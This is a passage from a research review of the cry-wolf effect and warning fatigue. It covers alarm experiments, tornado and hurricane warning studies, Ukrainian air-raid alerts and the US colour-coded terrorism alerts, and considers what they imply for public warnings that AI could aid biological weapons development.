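In the second experiment, 80 students did the same work but could check any alarm against accurate data. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted their sums. Nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, even when nine in ten were false. Of the 32 students whose alarms had the two lowest validities, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block. The rest mostly checked, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms when the validity was 0.1 and on 95% when it was 0.3. Checking slowed their other task, and students whose alarms had a validity of 0.5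 or less completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

These were separate experiments, and the second offered a larger bonus, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. But a drop from 16 of 35 students to none is large. Bliss's 2003 review of earlier studies also found that, for alarms with a validity of at least 0.5, up to 52% of people answered all or none when they could not check them, compared with at most 12% when they could.

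This laboratory result bears most directly on unverifiable warnings. A reader who hears that a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen, but cannot see the tests, is like the students in the first experiment. An official with access to the evidence is closer to the students in the second, who kept responding to alarms that were nearly always false. Withholding the evidence may therefore leave a warning open to doubt and also make people less likely to keep responding after several false alarms.

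Checking was less effective when people were busy. In the third experiment, with 60 students, only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms, although a check took about 14 seconds. In the fourth, another 60 students also had a third task. The 12 students whose alarms had a validity of 0.1 ignored most of them, and three of these students ignored more than 90%. Giving officials access to secret evidence may not help much if they have no time to read it.

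False alarms seem to affect how people respond to warnings more than how they respond to silence. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 people did a flight task while a second system sent signals that were 60% or 90% reliable. The rate of false alarms affected how readily they acted on an alarm, but not how much they relied on its absence. Manzey and colleagues found the same, although some other studies they cite did not. If this holds for AI, people who have stopped believing a developer's warnings might still believe its reassurances.

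### Salting the roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether a source can win back compliance by warning less often. In the experiment, which LeClerc's thesis describes in detail, 388 students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 simulated nights. The analysis included 354 of them. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

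A computer advised some students to salt whenever the chance of frost reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the 18 freezing nights. Half the advised groups also saw the probability of frost, and a control group saw only the temperature forecast.

LeClerc measured trust on a scale from 1 to 6. The compliance score compares students' decisions with those of the control group, so a score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

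| Threshold for advice | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust: advice alone | Trust: with probability | Compliance: advice alone | Compliance: with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became less common, by a little under half a standard deviation from the highest false-alarm ratio to the lowest, but compliance was low at both extremes. It may have been low at the lowest ratio because that advice, given at the 40% threshold, missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that this advice worked best, although it had no influence on what people did.

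Among students who saw only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. The change was a modest step towards warning less often, which Roulston and Smith had calculated a source should do when the public is intolerant of false alarms.

Adding the probability helped much more. At the 20% threshold, the average expected cost of a student's decisions was $1,084 a night in the control group, $1,050 with advice alone, and $991 with advice and a probability. Always following the advice would have cost $920, so advice alone achieved about a fifth of the possible saving, and advice with a probability more than half. Compliance also rose significantly, from 1.11 to 1.20, while the rise in trust fell just short of statistical significance. No group saw the probability without the advice, so the experiment cannot show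 whether the number made the advice more credible or helped students decide for themselves.

The students who saw only advice did overreact to false alarms. Although 64% of the recommendations to salt at the 20% threshold were false alarms, following all of them was still the best policy. In an earlier version of the task, where nearly 60% were false, students abandoned the advice after an average of only three nights. Early errors in that version also seemed to lower ratings of later forecasts. Students rated accurate forecasts at 2.86 out of 5 if they saw them first, but at 2.36 if they saw them after a block of less accurate ones.

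### Flat recommendations and probabilities

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, directly compared messages that gave the chance of a loss with messages that recommended an action. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. All of them knew the chance of loss averaged 50%. Some also saw the exact chance for each round, some only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, some both, and some neither.

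When protection cost 75 tokens, the best default was to take the risk and pay only if the forecast chance of loss was above 75%. In rounds with a forecast that high, students paid 62% of the time if they saw a flat recommendation and 88% if they saw the probability. When protection cost only 25 tokens, the best default was to pay, and the unusual message was an all-clear, which students followed 68% of the time with a flat recommendation and 94% with a probability. Flat recommendations worked slightly better when they told people to stick to the default.

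Past errors explain part of the gap. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each earlier error lowered the odds of following a call to depart from the default by about 5% for students who saw a probability and about 9% for those who saw only a recommendation. They counted any forecast that pointed to the wrong choice in hindsight, so these figures include missed events as well as false alarms. Bolton and Katok suggest that a flat recommendation is more vulnerable to errors because it conveys a certainty that the forecaster does not have. Students who see a forecast of 80% can expect nothing to happen one time in five, which they could not learn from "pay now".

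A warning that AI "could help terrorists build a biological weapon", with no probability attached, is more like the flat recommendations. Governments and companies would have to depart from what they would otherwise do to follow it, and flat recommendations performed worst in such cases.

Explaining how an adviser reaches its conclusions seems a poor substitute for giving the probability. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some of their 118 students exactly how the recommendation followed from the cost and the probability. This slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly increase how often students followed the advice. LeClerc tried both a mathematical explanation and a plain account of the long-run benefits with 169 students on the road-salting task, and neither helped. These explanations described the method in general, whereas Mackie's advice is to explain why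 a particular alarm was false. Publishing test methods may therefore do little to protect a developer's credibility if the developer doesn't also say how likely it thinks the harm is.

### A larger experiment with a small effect

Most participants in these studies were students. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an online experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. In each of ten rounds, representing ten seasons, participants saw a probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more. They then said how many of their 500 points, worth £5, they would pay for protection.

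For the first nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts and another received forecasts that often overstated the risk. False alarms occurred in 13% of the first group's rounds and 48% of the second's. In the tenth round, everyone received an accurate forecast. Among people who received a warning in that round, the first group offered 330 points on average and the second offered 305. The difference is about 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a small effect.

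The drop was also small given how inaccurate the forecasts were. In the group with many false alarms, the warnings gave an average probability of about 70%, but extreme weather followed only about 42% of them. A participant who judged the warnings entirely by that record would have offered about 40% less. Nine rounds are too few to justify relying entirely on the record, but participants did not overreact as the road-salting students had. One likely reason is that every participant saw a probability, which influenced their offers more than past experience did. Even those who had seen many false alarms offered more when the stated probability was higher.

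The effect lasted, however, as false alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offer about as much as false alarms in the last three. A third group, whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons, became more cautious and offered 349 points after a warning. Without a warning in the tenth round, this group offered 202 points, compared with 170 for those with the accurate history. Earlier false alarms made no difference to offers when there was no warning, which agrees with the alarm studies.

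### How far the results apply to AI-bio warnings

Participants in these experiments received forecasts or alarms in quick succession and could learn how accurate the warnings were. Bolton and Katok's students completed 100 rounds in about 45 minutes and saw each result immediately. Manzey and colleagues gave no feedback during their main trials, but their students already knew the alarm's exact record. People who hear AI-bio warnings get a few a year, usually about different models, and have no such record. None of these experiments tested alarms that were never confirmed or disproved, so they can't show whether people treat years without an attack as a series of false alarms.

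Without feedback, people may underrate even a good source. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students an aid for spotting faulty products. Students whose aid was right 90% of the time relied on it too little, although it was better at the task than they were. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the aid and their use of it. A developer whose warnings about biological weapons are sound has no comparable way to show that they are.

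The stakes were also tiny, at most a few pounds or dollars in most tasks. People might be slower to ignore a warning of mass death, or quicker to ignore it if acting on it required an expensive law. The false alarm ratios were modest too. LeClerc and Joslyn tested only ratios from 53% to 68%, but if a well-calibrated source warned of a 2% risk each time, 98% of its warnings would be false alarms.

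Two of the experiments cannot separate the cry-wolf effect from warning fatigue, because participants who received more false alarms also received more warnings overall. In the road-salting experiment, students with the highest false alarm ratio received 56 recommendations to salt, while those with the lowest received 15. In the online experiment, the group with more false alarms received warnings in 83% of rounds, compared with 51% for the other group. The number of warnings may explain some of the weaker response.

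A computer produced the forecasts in the weather and cost-loss tasks, so participants had to judge only whether the forecasts were accurate. Someone who hears a warning from an AI company must also judge whether the company is honest, and a false alarm could do more damage if the listener already suspects that the company has something to gain from raising it.

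## What studies of real warnings found

People who receive real warnings may be in danger, unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments. Studies of how people respond to real warnings conflict. Some found that people in places with many false alarms protect themselves less and die more often. Others found no effect, or found that people who reported more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

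The findings conflict partly because researchers have measured two different things. *Actual* false alarms are those in the official record, and *perceived* false alarms are those people think have happened. In two tornado surveys that measured both, people's estimates were almost unrelated to the record.

### Tornado warnings and the official record

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 by comparing tornadoes in areas with high and low false alarm ratios, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held across several definitions of the areas and choices of years. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period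 had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

Casualties are only an indirect measure of how people respond to warnings, because the records don't show whether victims heard a warning or ignored it. Trainor and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people what they had done. They interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event, and compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over three years. Their estimates imply that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

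Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms affect protective behaviour, and urged caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65. A more serious problem is that the interviews came from only 17 places, so there were at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare. The events ranged from false alarms in Tulsa and Denver to violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma. The analysis controlled for the average number of tornadoes in each county but not for the strength of the storm residents had just experienced. If counties with high ratios had weaker storms, their residents may have done less because they saw less danger.

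Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and whether people acted on tornado alerts. They ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016, of 4,162 people in total, in 12 southeastern states, where most US tornado deaths occur. About a quarter of the participants lived in mobile homes, which tornadoes destroy easily. Participants reported whether they had taken physical action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies, after an alert about a past tornado. The number of warnings their county had received over five years did not predict whether they had acted either.

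The four surveys are unlikely to have missed a real effect because they had too few participants. Based on the standard errors from the first two, a ratio ten points higher would probably change the odds of acting by between a 3% fall and a 15% rise. For the other two, the range is from a 6% fall to a 13% rise. An effect as large as the 18% fall in the telephone study should have shown up.

Both studies may still be right about the people they covered. In the Southeast, the average participant lived in a county where about 87% of warnings had been false, and about 30% lived where all of them had been. A resident may not notice the difference between 80% and 95%, but might notice the difference between 40% and 80%. Alerts had also changed by 2016, when many people received them on their phones. Memory could also explain the different results, because Lim and colleagues asked about a tornado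 that could have struck long before, while Trainor and colleagues asked about one from the previous few weeks.

### What people believe about the record

In the telephone study, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). In most of those areas, more than half of the warnings had been false. Participants in the southeastern surveys estimated the share of warnings that were false at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. Their estimates had almost no correlation with their county's record (about 0.01).

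In the telephone study, people with more trust in their local weather forecasters gave lower estimates. They may have trusted the forecasters because they remembered few errors, or overlooked errors because they already trusted them. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations.

The same difficulty affects *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), which found the clearest support for the chain of beliefs that the fable describes. The data came from an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone parts of the United States in September 2012, according to an earlier conference abstract (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013). People who thought the warnings were less accurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning.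 Ripberger and colleagues matched the answers to official records and found that experience of actual errors explained part of people's beliefs about accuracy, while knowledge and demographic differences explained some of the rest.

Lim and colleagues found the opposite for perceived false alarms. Each additional percentage point in a person's estimate of the false alarm ratio raised the odds of having taken protective action by about 0.8%. People who rated tornado alerts as more accurate were also more likely to have acted, by about 1.6% for each point. These results seem contradictory, because a warning system with more false alarms is less accurate.

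The two ratings were almost uncorrelated, so participants probably did not treat them as opposites. Someone who follows the weather closely may notice many warnings, remember many that came to nothing, and also take shelter more often. A high estimate of false alarms may therefore partly reflect attention to the weather. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they describe the finding as puzzling. The researcher Trujillo-Falcón later told NPR Illinois for *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026) that people who perceive more false alarms are more likely to shelter, and that the cry-wolf effect is smaller than one would expect.

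Other surveys have not found this pattern. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Nebraska undergraduates in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. They also cite a 2016 study by Lindell and others in which experience of false alarms had a very weak, statistically insignificant relation to whether people expected to shelter.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
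|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action in the past few weeks | Less action where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in the past few weeks | No significant link |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Less trust, and less willingness to act, among people who perceived more errors |
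| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action in a past tornado | No significant link |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Reported action in a past tornado | Slightly more action among people who perceived more false alarms |

None of these studies followed the same people through a series of warnings, so none shows anyone losing trust after a false alarm. Lim and colleagues asked people how false alarms would affect them. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% agreed that they would be more critical of them. A person can become more critical and still listen, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. When a tornado did not come, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and they felt no angrier than they had during the warning.

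The reasons people gave for not acting also suggest that distrust of the source is a minor cause. In the southeastern surveys, 1,341 people said they had not believed the storm was a threat and 868 said previous experience had indicated they were safe, but only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. The previous experience could include false alarms, but also tornadoes that had passed at a distance.

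### Missed events and trust

In the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, tornadoes that came without a warning, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's willingness to respond to future warnings. A source that issues fewer warnings to protect its credibility may therefore lose credibility when it fails to warn of a real event.

The false alarm ratio for US tornado warnings has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn of and the amount of notice they give. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes the change to a higher threshold for issuing warnings, not to greater skill. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit because tornadoes are more likely to kill people where false alarms are common. However, Simmons's casualty study with Sutter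 found that false alarms and the amount of notice affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties simply by exchanging one kind of error for the other.

When a disaster is rare and very severe, failing to warn may do more lasting damage to trust than a false alarm. Ardid and colleagues compare the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean, where no major eruption followed, with failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake and Whakaari. They write that people later judged the evacuation justified, while the failures to warn drew criticism for years. The comparison covers only a few well-known cases and does not measure trust, and people may have judged the evacuation more kindly because they knew how bad an eruption could be.

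### Close calls in hurricanes and floods

The public does not always use "false alarm" the way the National Weather Service does. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe one, 41% came close to the official definition, describing a reasonable warning of an event that failed to develop or went elsewhere. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them said forecasters had lied. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and about 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

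These answers suggest that many people care whether the person who issued a warning had good reason to, as well as whether the event happened. A *close call*, in which the danger was real but narrowly missed, may therefore leave trust intact although it is officially recorded as a false alarm. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, found that most people counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, even if it did not overflow or break through a levee.

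Hurricanes are good examples of close calls because people can follow a storm for days. In 1996, officials ordered evacuations in North and South Carolina before both Hurricane Bertha and Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina and missed most of South Carolina. As a result, many South Carolinians received two unnecessary evacuation orders in one season. Dow and Cutter studied their reaction in 1998. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes 2006) reports that the two orders had not made residents less willing to evacuate. Residents treated official orders as one of several considerations and planned to use various sources of weather information the next time.

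Forecasters still worry about the cry-wolf effect. Before Hurricane Sandy struck the northeastern United States in October 2012, a resident in its path told a reporter that people might ignore the warnings because so many earlier storms had been milder than predicted. *False Alarms and Near Misses* recounts that the National Weather Service added a message asking anyone who thought the storm was exaggerated to err on the side of caution.

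Barnes analysed a postal survey on flash floods, using responses from 419 people who lived in or beside Denver's floodplains. Most (78%) said they would prefer more warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls. Only 23% expected to lose confidence in later warnings after one or two such errors. This figure was 32% among people aged 18 to 35 and about 10% among those over 75.

The survey is weak evidence that repeated false alarms are harmless. Its questions were about "one or two" errors and did not separate false alarms from close calls. Only 16.5% of recipients replied, and people tired of warnings may be less likely to answer questions about them. Barnes acknowledges that people may not do what they say they will.

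Two cases involving dams suggest that the number of false alarms could matter. In a study cited by Barnes, a single false alarm about a dam failure in California frustrated residents but did not make them less willing to respond. In Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam, the warning siren has sounded falsely many times, and one resident told Nautilus that this had produced a cry-wolf effect. Others were distressed rather than indifferent, and one leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the siren test. These are the accounts of a few people, but they suggest that a survey measuring only complacency would miss some of the harm.

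Close calls are easy to recognise when the danger leaves visible signs. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), an article from Victoria University of Wellington, describes a storm off New Zealand in which a buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. Whether such waves flood a particular place depends on the tide, the shape of the coast and small changes in the storm. A resident whose street stayed dry could see from the buoy's readings that forecasters had been right about the sea. For an AI-bio warning, a close call would be a failed or abandoned attempt to make a biological weapon, which the public might never hear about.

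### A forecast that experts rejected

Most of these warnings came from government forecasters with recognised expertise, but a false alarm in 1990 came from someone outside the relevant profession. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, predicted about a 50% chance of a major earthquake in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States, within a couple of days of 3 December. He argued that tidal forces would trigger it. Although seismologists examined and rejected the forecast, it received enormous publicity. Some schools closed and reporters gathered in the town of New Madrid, Missouri, but no major earthquake occurred.

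The forecast gave a place, a date and a probability, so everyone could see that it had failed. If the cry-wolf effect were strong, people in the region should have taken later earthquake warnings less seriously. Atwood and Major examined this in their 1998 study *Exploring the "cry wolf" hypothesis*, which Trainor and colleagues list among the studies that found false alarms had little influence on how people saw or responded to later warnings.

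One false alarm may have been too few to cause a cry-wolf effect. Or people may have blamed Browning rather than earthquake scientists in general, especially since seismologists had rejected the forecast beforehand. The second explanation would make the case less reassuring for AI, because if AI companies, researchers and officials have all issued similar warnings, the public has no obvious way to tell who got it wrong.

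### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best field evidence on warning fatigue comes from the war in Ukraine. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022, using anonymous location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of those connected in the country. It compared how far devices moved in the 10 minutes before each alert and the 30 minutes after. These data recorded what people did, whereas most of the tornado studies relied on what people remembered or said they would do.

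People moved quickly after alerts in the first months of the war, but the response was much weaker from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline.

The weaker response does not seem to be explained by people switching from distant shelters to closer ones underground. Phones would then have kept dropping in altitude after an alert, as they did in March and April, but by the later stages the change had shrunk to roughly zero. Nor is the decline probably explained by people starting to shelter indoors behind two walls, as the government advised, because the response fell almost as much among people who were more than 100 metres from home throughout the alert and among those who were travelling.

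Van Dijcke and colleagues next tested whether a cry-wolf effect explained the decline. If people were responding less because so many alerts had been false, the decline should have been smaller where false alarms were less common. But the response declined about as much in places with a below-average share of false alarms over the previous two weeks as in places with an above-average share. Shorter periods gave similar results.

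Time spent under alert mattered more. Early in the war, people responded about equally however much time they had recently spent under alert. In later months, the response fell further among those who had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks. Van Dijcke and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

The researchers combined the movement data with records of civilian casualties to estimate how people's responses to alerts affected casualties. They estimated that responding to alerts prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as strongly as they did at first, 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided. These figures depend on a model in which more movement after an alert leads to fewer casualties, so they are less certain than the decline in movement.

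Fatigue is also hard to separate from disbelief. Even when an attack follows an alert, it misses most of the people who heard the alert. Residents may have learned that any one alert posed little danger to them personally, and a local count of false alarms would not capture that. Van Dijcke and colleagues mention "normalization to risk" as another name for what they observed. Someone used to a danger may have stopped paying attention, or may have reasonably decided that frequent sheltering is not worth the trouble.

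The decline was partly reversible. On several important dates, including Independence Day, the Ukrainian government issued nationwide warnings that it had highly credible intelligence of Russian operations. People responded about 50% more strongly to local alerts on those days than to similar alerts around the same time. People nearer the front line also responded more, and the response roughly halved at a distance of 275 kilometres. People who had heard hundreds of alerts still reacted when they had a new reason to think the danger was real. They could not inspect the intelligence behind the nationwide warnings, but the war had given them plenty of evidence that attacks happened.

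People may respond less to repeated messages for reasons other than fatigue. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) also used phone data. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, reports that phone connections fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts and that later messages had less and less effect. Many of the people most willing to leave had presumably already left, so there were fewer people left to persuade.

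### Warnings without a visible danger

Bushfire warnings resemble warnings about AI and biological weapons more closely than air-raid alerts do. In *Crying Wolf*, Mackie points out that cyclone forecasters track a storm that already exists, while authorities usually issue bushfire warnings when there is no fire, because heat, wind, dry ground and plentiful fuel could combine to produce one.

Mackie found that many researchers contradict themselves by calling the cry-wolf effect a myth and then describing people who hear repeated warnings as apathetic, desensitised or sceptical. Reser, for example, wrote in 1996 that there was little evidence for warning fatigue, but said in the same paper that repeated cyclone warnings can lead to inattention and complacency. Mackie also observed that there was no agreed way to define or measure warning fatigue, so it was hard to test whether it exists.

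Another of Mackie's examples suggests that warning fatigue depends on the type of danger. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman at first considered it a weak effect, arguing that people understand why forecasters prefer a false alarm to an unannounced disaster, just as they accept an oversensitive smoke alarm. Three years later, writing about influenza pandemics, Sandman expected false alarms to make the public very sceptical of the next declaration. Both statements could be true, although Mackie treats them as inconsistent. People see storms every year and learn what forecasters can and cannot predict, while pandemic warnings are rare and most people have no way to judge them.

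When people can check a warning against their surroundings, they usually do. Mackie describes residents who look at the horizon, note the temperature and wind direction, and call their neighbours before deciding what to do. Someone who appears to ignore a warning may have paid attention to it and found no sign of danger. Checking protects people from some false alarms, but it would work badly for a threat that gives no local signs until it is too late.

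Murray (2026) reported in *Environment Canada launches new weather warning system to address 'alert fatigue'* that the Canadian weather service introduced more targeted warnings for thunderstorms and tornadoes in August 2026 to reduce fatigue. Smaller warning areas should mean that fewer people receive alerts about storms that miss them. But Trujillo-Falcón told NPR Illinois that fatigue depended less on how often warnings came than on whether they were repetitive or ineffective, and recommended plain language instead of jargon. If this also holds for AI, a company that issues only a few warnings a year could still tire its audience by repeating the same wording.

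### Professionals who can see for themselves

Air traffic controllers receive automatic alerts when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 such alerts from US control centres to see whether false ones made controllers slow to react. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

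Air traffic controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly, as they would in a cry-wolf effect. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could judge the danger for themselves from their radar screens, so they could dismiss a false alert without becoming less responsive to a true one.

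This agrees with the laboratory finding that people keep responding to unreliable alarms if they can check them. It also shows why a lower overall response rate does not prove that a cry-wolf effect did harm. An official who reads the evidence behind an AI-bio warning and decides not to act may be behaving like these controllers.

### When the effect appears

The field evidence is too mixed to give a threshold at which people stop listening. It does suggest that a weaker response is more likely under certain conditions:

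- False alarms have happened many times. One or two seem to do little damage, as in the Carolinas and the California dam study.
- People cannot check the danger for themselves, or have no time to do so.
- They see no sign that the danger was real, and nobody explains why it did not arrive. A flooded river or a storm that turned away supplies both.
- Responding is costly and people have to do it repeatedly, as Ukrainians did during months of air-raid alerts. This can weaken the response even where false alarms are relatively uncommon.
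- The source has also failed to warn of real events.

The evidence for the first three conditions comes mainly from comparing different studies, not from research that varied one condition at a time. The tornado results also don't show whether the official record changes behaviour through people's beliefs or in some other way.

Almost all of this research concerns events whose outcome people can see. Even so, people in the southeastern United States greatly underestimated how many tornado warnings had been false. People who hear that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon never see a comparable outcome. Their opinion of how accurate the source has been is likely to depend even more on trust, news coverage and what other people say, although no field study has tested this for warnings that remain unresolved.

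## Three US security and biological alarm programmes whose evidence was hidden

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the US government began three programmes that warned of dangers: colour-coded terrorism alerts, a campaign to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, and a network of air samplers called BioWatch. Officials kept much of the evidence secret in all three, and the public could not check the warnings by looking at the sky or waiting a day, as they can with a storm warning. The programmes therefore resemble AI-bio warnings more closely than tornado sirens do. But none was an experiment, and several causes could explain how people responded to each.

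### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002 Tom Ridge, who then directed the White House Office of Homeland Security, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It rated the risk of a terrorist attack on a scale from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe), and it lasted until 2011. An orange alert meant a "high" risk, but the presidential directive that set up the system did not define "high". The directive also combined the probability of an attack with its likely severity, so orange could mean a probable small attack or an improbable large one. A federal plan from January 2001 had described in detail what intelligence would trigger each of its levels.

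*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), a study of why the Homeland Security Advisory System failed, counts eight orange alerts by mid-2007. The level never fell below yellow in the system's first five years. No alert ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Only one, for financial companies in August 2004, was publicly linked to later arrests, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them.

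Most recipients saw little more than the colour. When the level rose to orange in May 2003, the advisory listed possible targets that included nuclear power plants, dams, petrol stations, passenger trains, bridges and banks, and it recommended that businesses consider installing caller ID on their telephones. Officials removed passages from the advisories before publishing them, so state and local governments may have received better advice. But in a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organizations wanted more detail about the type, place and time of the threat. In 2005 government auditors reported that even federal agencies could not work out which precautions to take.

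The federal government could not order states, cities or companies to protect themselves, so it had to persuade them that precautions were worth the cost. Shapiro and Cohen argue that a government can do this either by sharing the evidence behind an alert or by earning enough trust that people will act without seeing it. The colour system did neither, because its designers assumed that people would trust national leaders.

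Shapiro and Cohen prefer confidence to published evidence, because publishing the evidence can expose intelligence sources. It can also make organizations that receive no specific warning feel safe and lower their guard, and terrorists can then attack them instead.

They use Bayes' rule to explain why confidence in alerts tends to wear away. The effect of an alert depends on how often listeners think the government issues one when no attack is coming. Suppose a police chief puts the chance of a terrorist attack somewhere in the country at 1% in any month, and believes the government would issue an alert in 80% of the months when an attack was coming and in 10% of the others. An alert then raises the chief's estimate to about 7.5%. After several alerts with no attack or arrest, the chief may decide that the government issues alerts in 30% of the months when no attack is coming. The next alert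 will then raise the estimate only to about 2.6%.

The number of possible targets matters even more in this example. If 50 cities are equally likely targets, a 7.5% chance of an attack somewhere means a 0.15% chance for each city. An alert that named only five cities would raise the figure to 1.5% for each, a tenfold increase, while the chief's loss of confidence cuts the estimate by about two-thirds. A city might therefore have trusted the government completely and still ignored a national alert because it saw no reason to pay for extra police.

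Shapiro and Cohen also point out that if an alert frightens attackers off, no attack happens, so the public cannot tell whether the alert was accurate. Officials could announce these successes, but politicians have a strong incentive to claim success whether or not it is true.

Their argument that confidence declines with each alert may be slightly too strong, because they assume that people treat an alert without an attack as a sign that no attack was coming. Someone who thinks that alerts can deter attackers should lose less confidence.

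The public knew about the system but did little in response. In the 2003 polls that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 73% of people could name the current level, 57% thought the system provided useful information, and 9% had changed their daily routines because of it. The 9% figure is weak evidence of disbelief, because officials did not always want people to change their routines. When they raised the level over the 2003 holiday season, they advised people to go about their business and travel as planned. Kenneth Allen, who ran a group that campaigned for better public warnings, told Congress that this advice made the threat harder to believe.

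Suspicion of political motives grew as well. In February 2003 the Bush administration lowered the level from orange to yellow. An anonymous official explained to reporters that this would let the administration raise the level again when the Iraq war began without going to red. In a poll in August 2004, during a presidential campaign, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. In another poll that month, about 40% of the public thought increases in the level were at least partly political.

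These suspicions had some basis. Researchers who allowed for the economy and other events found that President Bush's approval rating rose by about 2.75 points after major terrorism warnings. This does not prove that anyone issued a warning to gain votes. But Ridge said in 2005, after leaving office, that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the threat level and that his department had sometimes objected.

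The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then led by Ridge, tried to regain confidence by setting a stricter rule. From September 2003 it would raise the level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack". But after the London bombings of July 2005 it declared an orange alert for public transport, even though the new secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. It lowered the level a month later because it knew of no specific threats. Shapiro and Cohen conclude that the department had shown it could not be trusted to follow its own procedures.

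Local officials responded less strongly to later alerts. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did nothing comparable for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level for the first orange alert but stayed at yellow for later ones. Shapiro and Cohen call the evidence of declining confidence ample but "anecdotal". Local officials they interviewed in 2005 described the same pattern.

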